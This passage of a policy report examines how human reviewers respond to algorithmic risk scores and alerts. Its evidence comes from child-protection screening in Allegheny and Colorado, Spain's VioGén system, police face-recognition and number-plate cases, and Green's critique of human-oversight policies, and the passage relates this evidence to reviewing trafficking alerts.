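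De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a software fault that had displayed wrong scores to test whether staff would follow them. Displaying wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical. They excluded reports that staff had no discretion over, such as those alleging bodily injury, leaving 11,802 reports. They obtained the score that the software should have displayed for each report and compared reports with the same displayed score. If staff had followed the display blindly, they would have screened in the same share of these reports whether the score was right or wrong.

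The table shows what happened to reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| Displayed score | Share that staff screened in | Share of those that led to services for the family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Staff were about twice as likely to investigate when the software had underestimated the risk, and those investigations were more likely to lead to help for the family. They also screened in around 30% of reports with the lowest displayed scores. They therefore avoided many omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

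Staff took some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a mandatory flag. Afterwards they screened in 71% of such reports, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%. Yet they screened in only 66% of the reports that the software actually flagged, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

These results do not show that staff recognised when a score was wrong. The "correct" score was simply the one the model would have calculated from accurate data, and it could be wrong too. Because of the fault, the software often lacked a family's history that staff could still see in the records. Staff may have weighed the call and the records as usual and reached a better judgement than the displayed score without noticing a discrepancy. The family benefits either way, but staff who correct individual decisions like this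 may never discover that the software is faulty. The fault lasted until February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff succeeded because they had both the call and the original data, and because many had learned the job before the score existed. They also suggest that it may have mattered that the software gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, but it might equally have persuaded staff that they did not need to check the records.

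### When closing a case needed approval

In a later paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalysed the Allegheny data with stricter methods, adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the worker who took the call. They confirmed that staff avoided omission errors, but also found signs of what they call a slight tendency towards automation bias when the software displayed a mandatory flag.

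The researchers estimated that a mistaken flag made the odds that staff would screen in a report about 2.4 times as high as for a similar report without one. Investigators' visits to the mistakenly flagged families also seemed to lead to services less often than visits to similar families. One would expect this pattern from commission errors. But only 41 reports had a mistaken flag, and neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance (a p-value below 0.01).

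The finding is compatible with the earlier figure of 57%. Staff screened in a smaller share of the wrongly flagged reports than of flagged reports in general, but possibly a larger share than they would have without the flag. A rule that makes it more work to disagree with the score could lead even staff who distrust the score to screen in more of these reports.

In the reanalysis, the fault did not affect cases at random, and the researchers could partly predict from other facts about a case whether its score would be wrong. Families whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than other families with the same correct score. Some of the staff's apparent skill in the first study may therefore reflect dangers that neither version of the score captured, though staff still had to notice those dangers.

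Fogliato and colleagues also considered what would have happened if the software had decided alone, selecting the highest-scoring reports for investigation at the same overall rate as staff. It would have screened in 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. Staff who used the score screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points. The gap was also nine points before staff had the tool, so they avoided the wider gap that full automation would have produced but did not narrow the existing one.

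### Senior and junior staff

De-Arteaga and her colleagues wondered whether staff who joined after the tool arrived would correct its mistakes as well as staff who had worked without it. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 Allegheny reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior workers, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 after, with 16 junior workers who had started later and 49 temporary workers.

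Junior workers' decisions tracked the score slightly more closely than senior workers' did. After adjustment for the facts of the case, each extra point raised the chance that a junior worker would screen in a report by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a senior worker. Senior workers also screened in more reports overall. They may have been more cautious, or supervisors may have given them cases that were harder in ways the data did not record.

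Among reports with both the displayed and the correct score, Cheng and Chouldechova found no reliable difference in how well the groups compensated for the fault. This is reassuring about newer staff, though everyone in the study still had access to the call and the records.

All groups responded much more to scores that were too low than to scores that were too high. Staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a report whose score was too low than other reports with the same displayed score and similar facts, but only about 4 points less likely to screen in one whose score was too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to spot, and that staff may prefer an unnecessary investigation to a missed child. The overestimates may also have been smaller errors that needed less correction.

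Allegheny staff were best at catching cases that the software had scored too low, which they could do because they saw every report whatever its score. Police reviewers who see only the advertisements flagged for trafficking cannot catch those the software missed. Their main task is to reject false alerts, which resemble scores that are too high, and the Allegheny evidence that staff can correct such errors is weaker.

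### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies cannot show whether the tool made children safer, because the county gave it to all hotline staff at once. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they do not name, between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Staff could see risk scores for a randomly chosen half of households, and each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

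Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to review new reports. After someone read the allegation aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score if it was available. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed on a decision. Using the score was voluntary, but the teams' notes record it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could have seen it.

To measure harm without relying on the agency's own judgments, Grimon and Mills obtained hospital records for the whole state. They combined six measures into an index: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment, and injuries from assault or self-harm. They started counting visits 30 days after the report, so that medical checks prompted by the investigation would not distort the results.

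The table gives the main results. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Outcome when teams had access to the score | Result | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | Significant (p = 0.046), but not a measure fixed in advance |
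| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 60% fewer | Significant (p = 0.004), but not planned in advance |
| Hospital admissions for injury | 21% fewer | Suggestive (p = 0.068) |
| Investigators finding an injury on a child they visited | About 11% of children instead of 6% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Difference in harm between disadvantaged and other children | 50% to 80% smaller | Could be chance |
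| Investigations of Black children | 13 percentage points lower | Imprecise, based on 170 children |

Injury admissions fell from about 17 per 100 children to 13. That would be a large benefit from such a simple tool, but the trial does not firmly establish it. The evidence for the combined index is somewhat better. All six of its components fell, though none significantly by itself. Grimon and Mills had registered the components before the trial, but not the way they combined them. When they instead counted hospital visits in any of the six categories, the reduction was 13%, with a p-value of 0.10.

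For 11% of the children whose teams should have had access to the score, staff tried to look it up but found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than children in the control group, which supports the idea that the score itself helped.

Among children with below-median risk scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With the tool, the two rates were similar. Grimon and Mills found no clear increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children. However, some of the groups they compared contained as few as 23 children, so a few different decisions could change these results considerably.

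The researchers have corrected two claims from earlier drafts. A software problem had made the reduction in disparities look highly significant. The apparent finding that the tool slightly weakened the link between high scores and investigations came from including 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the score. Older summaries may therefore overstate the evidence. One of the tool's developers co-leads the research programme that the study belongs to, though the researchers registered the trial in advance and used outside hospital data.

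### How a score can help people who do not follow it

Teams with the tool seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They investigated no more families overall than teams without it, and investigated high-scoring children no more often. The children they screened out went on to suffer somewhat less harm than those screened out by teams without the tool. This suggests that teams with the tool missed fewer children in danger, but the difference in harm was only marginally significant.

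Grimon and Mills suggest that the score may have helped by saving teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them freer to ask what had changed. In notes from team discussions, teams with the score were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words that placed events in time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". They also mentioned siblings and custody slightly more often. The benefits were concentrated in harder cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in the notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

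Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that the score also worked as a reminder to think about family history, whatever number it displayed. If so, an agency might get part of the benefit from a well-organised summary of the file, without anchoring staff to a number.

The trial supports giving workers a score, but it did not test whether they can catch a machine's errors. Nobody deliberately showed workers wrong scores or told any group to follow the software.

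### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

State law requires some investigations that a risk score would not recommend, so Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide for a third group of children. Instead, they used the control group to estimate what would have happened. They ranked those children by risk score and assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. Comparing these selections with the teams' decisions divided the children into four groups.

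| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Team investigated** | Use the harm that actually occurred | Use the harm that actually occurred, assuming the child would have done no worse without a visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred | Use the harm that actually occurred |

The assumption in the top-right cell, that every investigation the algorithm would have skipped was useless, favours the algorithm. In the bottom-left cell, nobody knows how much a visit would have helped, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values.

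Even with these generous assumptions, the algorithm did not clearly beat the teams that had used the score. The teams' estimated results were slightly better when the researchers assumed realistic benefits from a visit, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For child harm, the calculation supports the claim that automation would probably not have done much better than the teams, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation.

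The evidence about fairness is stronger. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without it. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the extra investigations would have further reduced harm to those children.

The researchers also examined whether the county should require an investigation for the highest scores. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out later suffered far more harm than average. When teams could see the score, screened-out children with a score of 20 suffered only slightly more harm than average, though the evidence for this improvement was again only suggestive (p = 0.07). The teams were apparently already finding many of the most endangered high-scoring children, so a compulsory rule would have added many investigations for a modest gain.

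### Teams that explained the score away

Douglas County, also in Colorado, uses a similar tool from the same developers. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines what staff there said to each other, using transcripts of 41 video-recorded meetings. Teams discussed 207 reports in these meetings and could see a score for some of them. Staff spent about 12 minutes on each report, ranging from one minute to 40.

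These teams reviewed the family's history, read the new report and reached an initial view before opening the risk score. If the score matched their view, they moved on. Eiermann and colleagues saw nobody question such a score, and one worker said that a low score "sounds about right". Staff had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. One worker called 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

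Teams paid most attention to a score when it was extreme and contradicted their own judgment, but they usually explained it away. They said that the software gave too much weight to old problems or to factors such as drinking, or that it had no information about the current situation. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.

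Some of these objections were sound, since the software did not use the new allegation. Others were guesses, as when staff sometimes assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the model did not include criminal records. Staff raised such objections only when they disagreed with the result, which resembles the selective adherence in some of the experiments with officials.

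Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both in favour of investigation. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a report of physical abuse with unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to contact colleagues already handling an earlier report about the same child, so that someone would talk to the family about a new allegation of sexual abuse. Across all the reports, they found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

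The transcripts give no sign that the teams trusted the tool blindly, but they cannot show whether the teams were right to resist it. The teams corrected the software if the high-scoring children they screened out were safe, but showed algorithm aversion if those children came to harm. The recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, and staff knew that researchers were watching, so the staff may have been more careful than usual.

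A randomised trial in the same county by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman does not settle the question. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates but was too small to detect effects on what later happened to children. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted the trial, and the researchers randomised teams each day rather than households. A later report about a family in the control group could therefore go to a team with the score, which made the two groups less distinct. Eiermann and colleagues add that teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

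### Why the results differ

Staff in all three counties saw risk scores from 1 to 20, but the scores influenced them in different ways. Part of the difference may be due to when staff saw the score.

| | Allegheny County | Unnamed Colorado county | Douglas County |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | One hotline worker, who reports to a supervisor | A team of about five | A team |
| When they see the score | After entering the details of the call | After hearing the allegation, before deciding | After forming an initial view |
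| Extra step to reject a high score | Supervisor's approval | None | None |
| Effect on decisions | More investigations of the highest-scoring cases | Better choices among families with similar scores | Two changed decisions in the transcripts |

In Douglas County, staff had already committed to a judgment before they saw the score, as the West Point cadets had before they received advice. This limits both the harm from a bad score and the benefit from a good one. In the unnamed county, the team saw the score while still deciding, so it could shape the discussion. Allegheny's mandatory flag had the most direct influence, and Allegheny is also where researchers found signs of automation bias.

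Other differences could matter as much. The counties differed in staff, in training and in the share of families they had the capacity to investigate, and the three research teams measured different things. Nobody has randomly varied when the same workers see a score in this setting, so timing is only a plausible explanation.

### What a trafficking unit may lack

Child-protection staff start with a fresh account, which the software has not seen, of what may be happening to a particular child. An officer who reviews a sex advertisement may have only the text and pictures that produced the alert. Grimon and Mills think this independent information may have been essential to their result, because it gave workers an advantage over the algorithm and showed them where that advantage lay. A trafficking unit could give its reviewers a similar advantage by having them check outside records. A bank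 analyst can look at a customer's wider account, but may add little if the software has already analysed the same transactions.

Group discussion gives someone a chance to object. Teams made the decisions in both Colorado counties, and in the unnamed county they had to agree unanimously. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams achieved more equal treatment on some measures, but they did not assign team sizes at random or compare teams with people working alone. Allegheny's hotline workers, who worked without teams, also resisted many wrong scores, so discussion may help without being necessary.

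Careful review also takes staff time. If a team of five spent Douglas County's average of 12 minutes on each of the 1,140 alerts in the earlier advertising example, it would use 1,140 hours, most of them on false alerts. Few units have that many hours to spare, and a single officer who skims the same alerts would be doing a different task from the one these researchers studied.

The agencies also had a known, if imperfect, outcome to check against. They could see which children they later removed, and Grimon and Mills could count injuries in hospital records that the agency had not produced. Trafficking has no comparable record. A police force that discovered a fault like Allegheny's could recalculate its old scores from the corrected data, but it would find it much harder to learn whether its officers' overrides had spared innocent people or left victims without help.

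## Police records and case reports of acting on machine output

Police across most of Spain use a computer-generated score to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. The system, VioGén, has produced nearly three million assessments since it started in 2007. Officers are supposed to depart from a score when the evidence contradicts it, but they reportedly accept 95% of scores. Sanz Gallardo (2026) concludes in *AI that suggests solutions*, an article in an Italian legal journal, that human oversight has become a formality, which may be true but cannot be established from the 95% figure.

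### How VioGén sets protection

When a woman reports an assault, an officer interviews her and fills in a form. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* describes a version with 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, whether his attacks have escalated in the last six months and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The officer can also consult witnesses, documents and police databases. A formula weights the answers and assigns one of five risk levels. The Interior Ministry has refused to let outsiders audit it.

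Each level has its own protection. The table combines the newspaper's account with the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

| Risk level | What police do |
| --- | --- |
| Negligible or low | Mainly follow-up calls |
| Medium | A named officer follows up within 30 days |
| High | Follow-up within a week, sometimes with an officer escort |
| Extreme | Round-the-clock protection |

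Women at the higher risk levels may also get patrols near their homes, a place in a shelter or monitoring of the man's movements. One level can make a large difference. Lina died in a fire at her home in Benalmádena three weeks after police assessed her as medium risk, before her follow-up was due. Police arrested her former partner.

Prosecutors and judges also see the VioGén score. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman went to police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her, and the system rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. But a judge in Málaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women with low scores and refuses them to women with high ones.

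Some mistakes happen before there is a score to review. Lobna Hemid reported her husband in January 2022, after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, police accepted this, and he killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours had heard her screams, but they told The New York Times that police never interviewed them. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. An officer who checked the score only against that interview would probably not have seen what was missing. A trafficking victim who is afraid to talk could also get a low score because her interview is incomplete.

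### Low scores among women who were killed

By 2024, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry would not release their scores, so The New York Times used reports by a Spanish judicial agency that covered 98 of the killings. VioGén had scored 55 of those 98 women (56%) as negligible or low risk.

Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, which would be only 22%. The article cites another organisation's analysis, which relied on the newspaper's data, and at some point 247 replaced the correct total. Nobody outside the government knows how VioGén scored the other 149 women.

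Most women get low scores, so the correct figure does not show that the score was worse than useless. When the newspaper published its investigation, police classified 83% of active cases as facing little risk. If "little risk" means negligible or low, and if the 98 women came from a similar population, women with medium or higher scores were nearly four times as likely to be killed as those with lower scores, despite getting more protection. This comparison is rough because the killings date from different years than the 83% figure. It suggests that the score did identify women in greater danger, but that most of those killed were still among the women police helped least.

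The ministry objects that the risk scores of murdered women are a poor test of VioGén, because some were killed more than a year after their first assessment and others by a different partner. It also credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. The system was introduced alongside a new law and more organised protection, so the score's contribution cannot be determined from this fall.

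### What 95% acceptance means

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and the BBC both trace the 95% figure to a 2014 study, though the New York Times attributes it to officials, and Sanz Gallardo to an audit by Eticas, a group that studies the social effects of technology. The figure therefore predates a major revision of VioGén in 2019, which added a separate calculation of the risk of a lethal attack and nearly doubled the number of high-risk cases. Officers may treat the newer scores differently.

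Even in 2014, the figure did not measure how well officers reviewed the scores. Suppose VioGén produces 1,000 scores, all the wrong ones are too low, and officers raise 50. They have accepted 95% of the scores, regardless of how many were wrong or whether they raised the right ones.

| | 50 wrong scores, overrides well chosen | 50 wrong scores, overrides at random | 200 wrong scores, overrides well chosen |
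| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong scores corrected | 50 | 2 or 3 | 50 |
| Wrong scores left in place | 0 | 47 or 48 | 150 |
| Correct scores made wrong | 0 | 47 or 48 | 0 |
| Wrong scores after review | 0 | 95 | 150 |

In the first column, the officers correct every wrong score and leave the right ones alone. In the second, their changes nearly double the number of wrong scores. The third column shows that the acceptance rate does set an upper limit on corrections, because officers who change 5% of scores cannot correct more than 5% of them, however skilled they are.

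VioGén probably makes enough mistakes for that ceiling to matter. The Colorado child-protection model ranked pairs of cases correctly about 76% of the time. On the same measure, VioGén's accuracy was about 66% to 80% in a 2017 study by its own research team, according to AlgorithmWatch. These figures cannot be converted into a number of wrong scores, though, and it is hard to tell which individual scores are wrong. About 14% of women rated low risk later reported further harm, but those ratings were not necessarily wrong, because low risk still means some risk. A woman rated at high risk may stay safe because police guard her day and night, which makes a correct score look like an overestimate.

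Accepting a VioGén score also does not necessarily show automation bias, because the officer supplies the answers from which the score is calculated. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger will often have ticked the boxes that produce a high score, so some agreement is expected even without automation bias. An officer who disagrees with the score can also change an answer instead of the result. Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, cites two earlier studies in which offender managers used their discretion over the inputs to get scores that matched their own judgement. If Spanish officers do this, these cases would appear as acceptance in a record of overrides.

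Some officers may trust VioGén too much. Few of those who use it have much training in domestic violence, and AlgorithmWatch reports criticism that some rely on it blindly. But raising a score commits colleagues to visits and patrols, and a military police commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. An officer might accept a low score because she trusts the software, because she agrees with the score, or because nobody is free to do more, and the police records would look the same in each case. Juan José Medina, a criminologist who has studied VioGén, told the BBC that there are no good answers on how officers use it.

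### The 2025 reform

The Interior Ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2 in 2025. Sanz Gallardo describes three main changes. The lowest risk category no longer exists. Officers must record qualitative information about a woman's circumstances, because fear or dependence on the man may keep her from answering the standard questions fully. Police also draw up a personal protection plan for each woman and coordinate better with other agencies, so that her protection depends less on her score.

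The second change looks the most promising for human review. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County could compensate for wrong scores because they had evidence that the software lacked. A fuller interview could give Spanish officers similar evidence, but only if they have time to conduct it. Abolishing the lowest category removes a falsely reassuring label, but the same women could move into the next category up and get much the same follow-up calls. Sanz Gallardo presents the reform as a way to restore officers' judgement but gives no figures on whether they now depart from the score more often or more wisely.

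### More names than officers

Marciniak's 2018 interviews with seven officers and managers in a mid-sized English police force show more of what happens between a score and a decision. The force had been scoring suspects and convicted offenders since 2016. The software multiplied a person's predicted risk of reoffending by a harm score, in which a murder counted 100 points and a burglary 40. Officers could open the case files behind a score from the same screen.

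Officers found mistakes by checking the files. A chief inspector did not recognise one woman on the force's "most wanted" list. The files showed that police had arrested her with more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry and never charged her, but the arrest had raised her score. Officers took her off the list. The same chief inspector said the score was right in another case, where the first officers on the scene had wrongly treated a threat between two brothers as a minor domestic incident. One brother had a high score, and his history suggested that he might well stab the other. Police then put stricter safeguards in place.

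Both accounts depend on someone taking the time to read the file. The interviewees valued the scores because they could not keep track of everyone arrested for burglary or robbery, but a list of high-risk people does not provide extra officers to deal with them. The chief inspector received a new set of names every few weeks, while work with each person took three to six months. With no policy for choosing among them, the chief inspector relied on "gut instinct" and tried to manage "maybe the top one or two".

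Override rates are hard to use as a measure of review because the records may not show why an officer did not act. If she does nothing about the third name on the list, she may have examined the file and found the score exaggerated, or she may have run out of time and not reviewed it at all. A trafficking unit with 60 leads and enough staff for ten has the same difficulty.

The scores also changed what officers could be blamed for. The chief inspector feared that after a serious incident police would be asked why they had not acted on a high score. Officers therefore made sure they could defend a decision to disregard a score, even if only by recording that they had looked at it. This gives them a reason to open the file, but it also makes agreeing with the score safer for an officer who is unsure, because no one is likely to ask why she followed it.

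Marciniak chose interviewees from a list of "power users", who had given the developers feedback or used the software most, and does not claim that they are typical. They were more likely than their colleagues to know where the software's errors came from, and probably more enthusiastic about it. Because he did not watch them work, the interviews show that officers can catch wrong scores, but not how many they miss.

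### A face match and a packet of crisps

Case reports can show how a wrong alert got past each person who might have stopped it, but not how often this happens. False alerts that reviewers reject rarely become news, and people may never find out that police stopped them because of software. The cases that become public often come from lawyers and campaigners, who have good reason to choose the clearest ones.

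Facial recognition software wrongly connected Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, with frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after her four grandchildren, and she spent five months in jail before her release on Christmas Eve 2025. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, University of Virginia researchers, describe the case in an article that Salon republished. They do not say who compared the photographs or what other evidence police had, so it is unclear from their account whether an investigator trusted the software too much or made an independent mistake.

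The Lipps case shows roughly where the checking failed. Between the match and the arrest, nobody established that Lipps had been somewhere else when the frauds took place, and the mistake went uncorrected for five months while she was detained. Looking at the pictures again might not have helped, because the software searches for faces that resemble the suspect's. If one person in a million looked enough like a suspect to fool an investigator, a database of 10 million people would contain about ten of them.

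A face match between a sex advertisement and a missing child carries the same danger, so a reviewer needs evidence other than the face. Rules that require corroboration before an arrest exist for this reason.

In the second case, the mistake lasted minutes. On 20 October 2025, 17-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside his Baltimore high school after football practice when a camera system misidentified a bag of Doritos in his pocket as a gun. Police arrived with weapons drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

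According to some reports, reviewers had already cancelled the alert, though Lungu and Johnson do not mention this. If the reports are right, the reviewers did their job, but the cancellation did not stop the police response. If they are wrong, either the review of the image failed or officers were sent before anyone had reviewed it. The remedies differ, since better training for reviewers would not help a cancellation reach the officers.

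A study that measured only whether reviewers recognise false alarms would count a cancelled alert as a success, even if police later pointed guns at the person it flagged. The same could happen with a trafficking alert if an analyst rejects a match after a colleague has passed it to a local force.

Lungu and Johnson argue that officers tend not to learn how uncertain a machine's output is. The software calculates a probability, and somebody chooses the threshold above which it produces an alert. An officer who hears only that there may be a gun at a school cannot tell whether the image barely passed the threshold, and has little time to ask.

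### Drivers with "suspicious" journeys

The stops closest to trafficking work involve number-plate cameras. The US Border Patrol runs a programme that analyses vehicles' origins, destinations and routes. The Associated Press reported that an algorithm can flag an unusual pattern for a person to inspect (Tau and Burke, 2025, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*). Agents may then tip off local police, who look for a traffic offence to justify pulling the driver over. The agency decides for itself which behaviour suggests drug or human trafficking. Its signs have included driving on back roads, using a rental car and making short trips to the border region.

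In March 2022, Alek Schott, who sells oilfield equipment, drove from Houston to a customer's site near Carrizo Springs in south Texas and started home the next day. According to STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver's Rights* (2026), intelligence staff described the trip as a "one-day turnaround", a pattern that officers sometimes associate with drug or human trafficking. They also reported that he had travelled with a woman and dropped her at a hotel. She was a business contact who had gone with him to a product demonstration.

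The tip reached Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, through a WhatsApp group. Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* reports that Babb knew the sender only as "Kiki" and believed Kiki worked at a federal intelligence centre. Babb stopped Schott for supposedly drifting over the line at the edge of the road, but Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had stayed in his lane. Babb held him for 76 minutes while deputies searched his truck and found nothing illegal.

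At least two people could have stopped this. Someone at the federal end saw the journey and passed it on, even though, according to Tau and Burke, agents knew that Schott had met a colleague and driven with her to a business meeting. Babb then treated the tip as a reason to search the truck. He had no good way to assess it, since he did not know who had sent it or how that person had judged the journey. In effect, the check on the tip was the roadside search itself, which Schott had to go through.

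In September 2026, a federal jury found that the county had violated Schott's constitutional rights and awarded him the $76 he had asked for, a dollar for each minute. To hold the county liable, he had to show that its policy or custom, not just one deputy's carelessness, had caused the violation. The verdict does not make number-plate readers unlawful. The sheriff's office did not comment, and much of the detail in Texas Public Radio's *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff* (2026) comes from Schott's lawyers.

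The accounts also leave it unclear whether an algorithm flagged Schott's journey or an analyst noticed it in the camera records. If an analyst did, it would be wrong to call this automation bias, because it was ordinary human suspicion with better data.

The same doubt applies to the case of Grace Knowles, which opens *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union. Knowles, a Virginia woman in her twenties, was driving from New Orleans towards Florida in September 2025 when an officer stopped her, saying she had been in the left lane too long. He later told her he worked for the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. She remembers him mentioning human trafficking or drug trafficking, but is not sure what he said about his own role. He showed her a map of where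 cameras had recorded her car.

Stanley takes this to mean that a surveillance system had judged her journey suspicious, but the officer could also have reached that conclusion himself by looking at the map. Either way, he treated a gap in the data as evidence against her, thinking she was lying about New Orleans because the cameras had no record of her there. He relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. Unlike many laboratory participants, he changed his mind when he saw contrary evidence, but he looked for it only after he had stopped her.

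In another case, police arrested a driver after their search had failed to support the tip. In February 2025, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who drove for a small company that carries furniture and other belongings to families in Mexico. The stated reason was driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, but Border Patrol had asked for the stop and suggested he might be carrying contraband. Officers found none. They arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers who usually paid that way. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money and the vehicle. His employer told Tau and Burke that clearing his name and recovering the trailer had cost about $20,000 in legal fees.

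The officers may have seen the cash as suspicious because the tip had led them to expect a crime, or they might have arrested any driver with that much money. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the same officers did when they found similar sums during stops without a tip.

Greenwood (2026) notes in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* that police also use the cameras to find stolen vehicles and develop leads. When a plate matches that of a stolen car, an officer can check the number and the theft report before stopping anyone. The officer has no comparable fact to check when a journey is flagged as "suspicious" or when a trafficking alert is based on travel patterns.

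Claims about how often such stops succeed vary widely. A former Border Patrol agent in California told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another part of the agency knew of no successful seizures based on number-plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most searches find nothing.

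These are recollections and a roadside remark, and finding drugs or cash is not the same as finding a trafficking victim. Schott's lawyers say Bexar County used the practice on thousands of drivers over four years. The nationwide total is unknown. Border Patrol could help settle the matter by publishing how many vehicles its system flags, how many of those flags agents reject and what police find in the cars they stop. But its parent agency says it withholds operational details for national security reasons.

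## When human review is real and when it is nominal

Governments often let software influence serious decisions about people on the condition that a person reviews its output. This requirement achieves little if the review is nominal, meaning that it formally exists but cannot change the outcome or never does in practice. For example, the deputy who searched Alek Schott's truck in Texas was free to ignore the tip about Schott's journey but had no good way to judge it.

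### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress the official's discretion to depart from the software's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which broadly means that reviewers can overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

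Green first claims that people cannot do what these policies require. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to evade because, read literally, it stops applying once an official clicks "approve". Discretion can also make decisions worse. American judges have often overridden software that recommended releasing a defendant, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Green also cites evidence that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

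Green also claims that these policies legitimize faulty tools, because the promise of a human check makes a tool seem safe to adopt. The reviewer then takes the blame when something goes wrong. After police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a wrong face match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to put such a system into use.

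A tool that is usually wrong can still be useful for finding leads, as the earlier example of 1,140 alerts showed, but it is safe only if somebody reliably rejects the wrong alerts. A police chief who knows that most matches are wrong has good reason to check whether officers can do this before they start making arrests.

### Where the evidence goes against Green

Some workers do correct a machine's errors, as hotline staff in Allegheny County did with many faulty scores. Green mentions this finding but also cites a study in which wrong advice made experts less accurate. He wrote before the Colorado trial, whose results were fairly encouraging.

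Staff in both places had evidence that the software lacked, unlike participants in many experiments. Green's sweeping conclusion may therefore hold only for reviewers without such evidence. But the Allegheny staff were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and it is the scores that are too high that resemble false trafficking alerts.

One of Green's arguments applies poorly to trafficking alerts. He points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them. But police use software to scan advertisements mainly because nobody can read them all. An officer who searches police records or talks to a support worker may well understand one woman's situation better than the software does. If the officer only rereads the advertisement, Green's objection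 applies.

Green recommends that agencies improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. But when trafficking is rare, even a much improved tool may be wrong in most of its alerts. A force that uses such a tool depends on its reviewers, so it needs to know how well they judge alerts.

### Decisions that only look human

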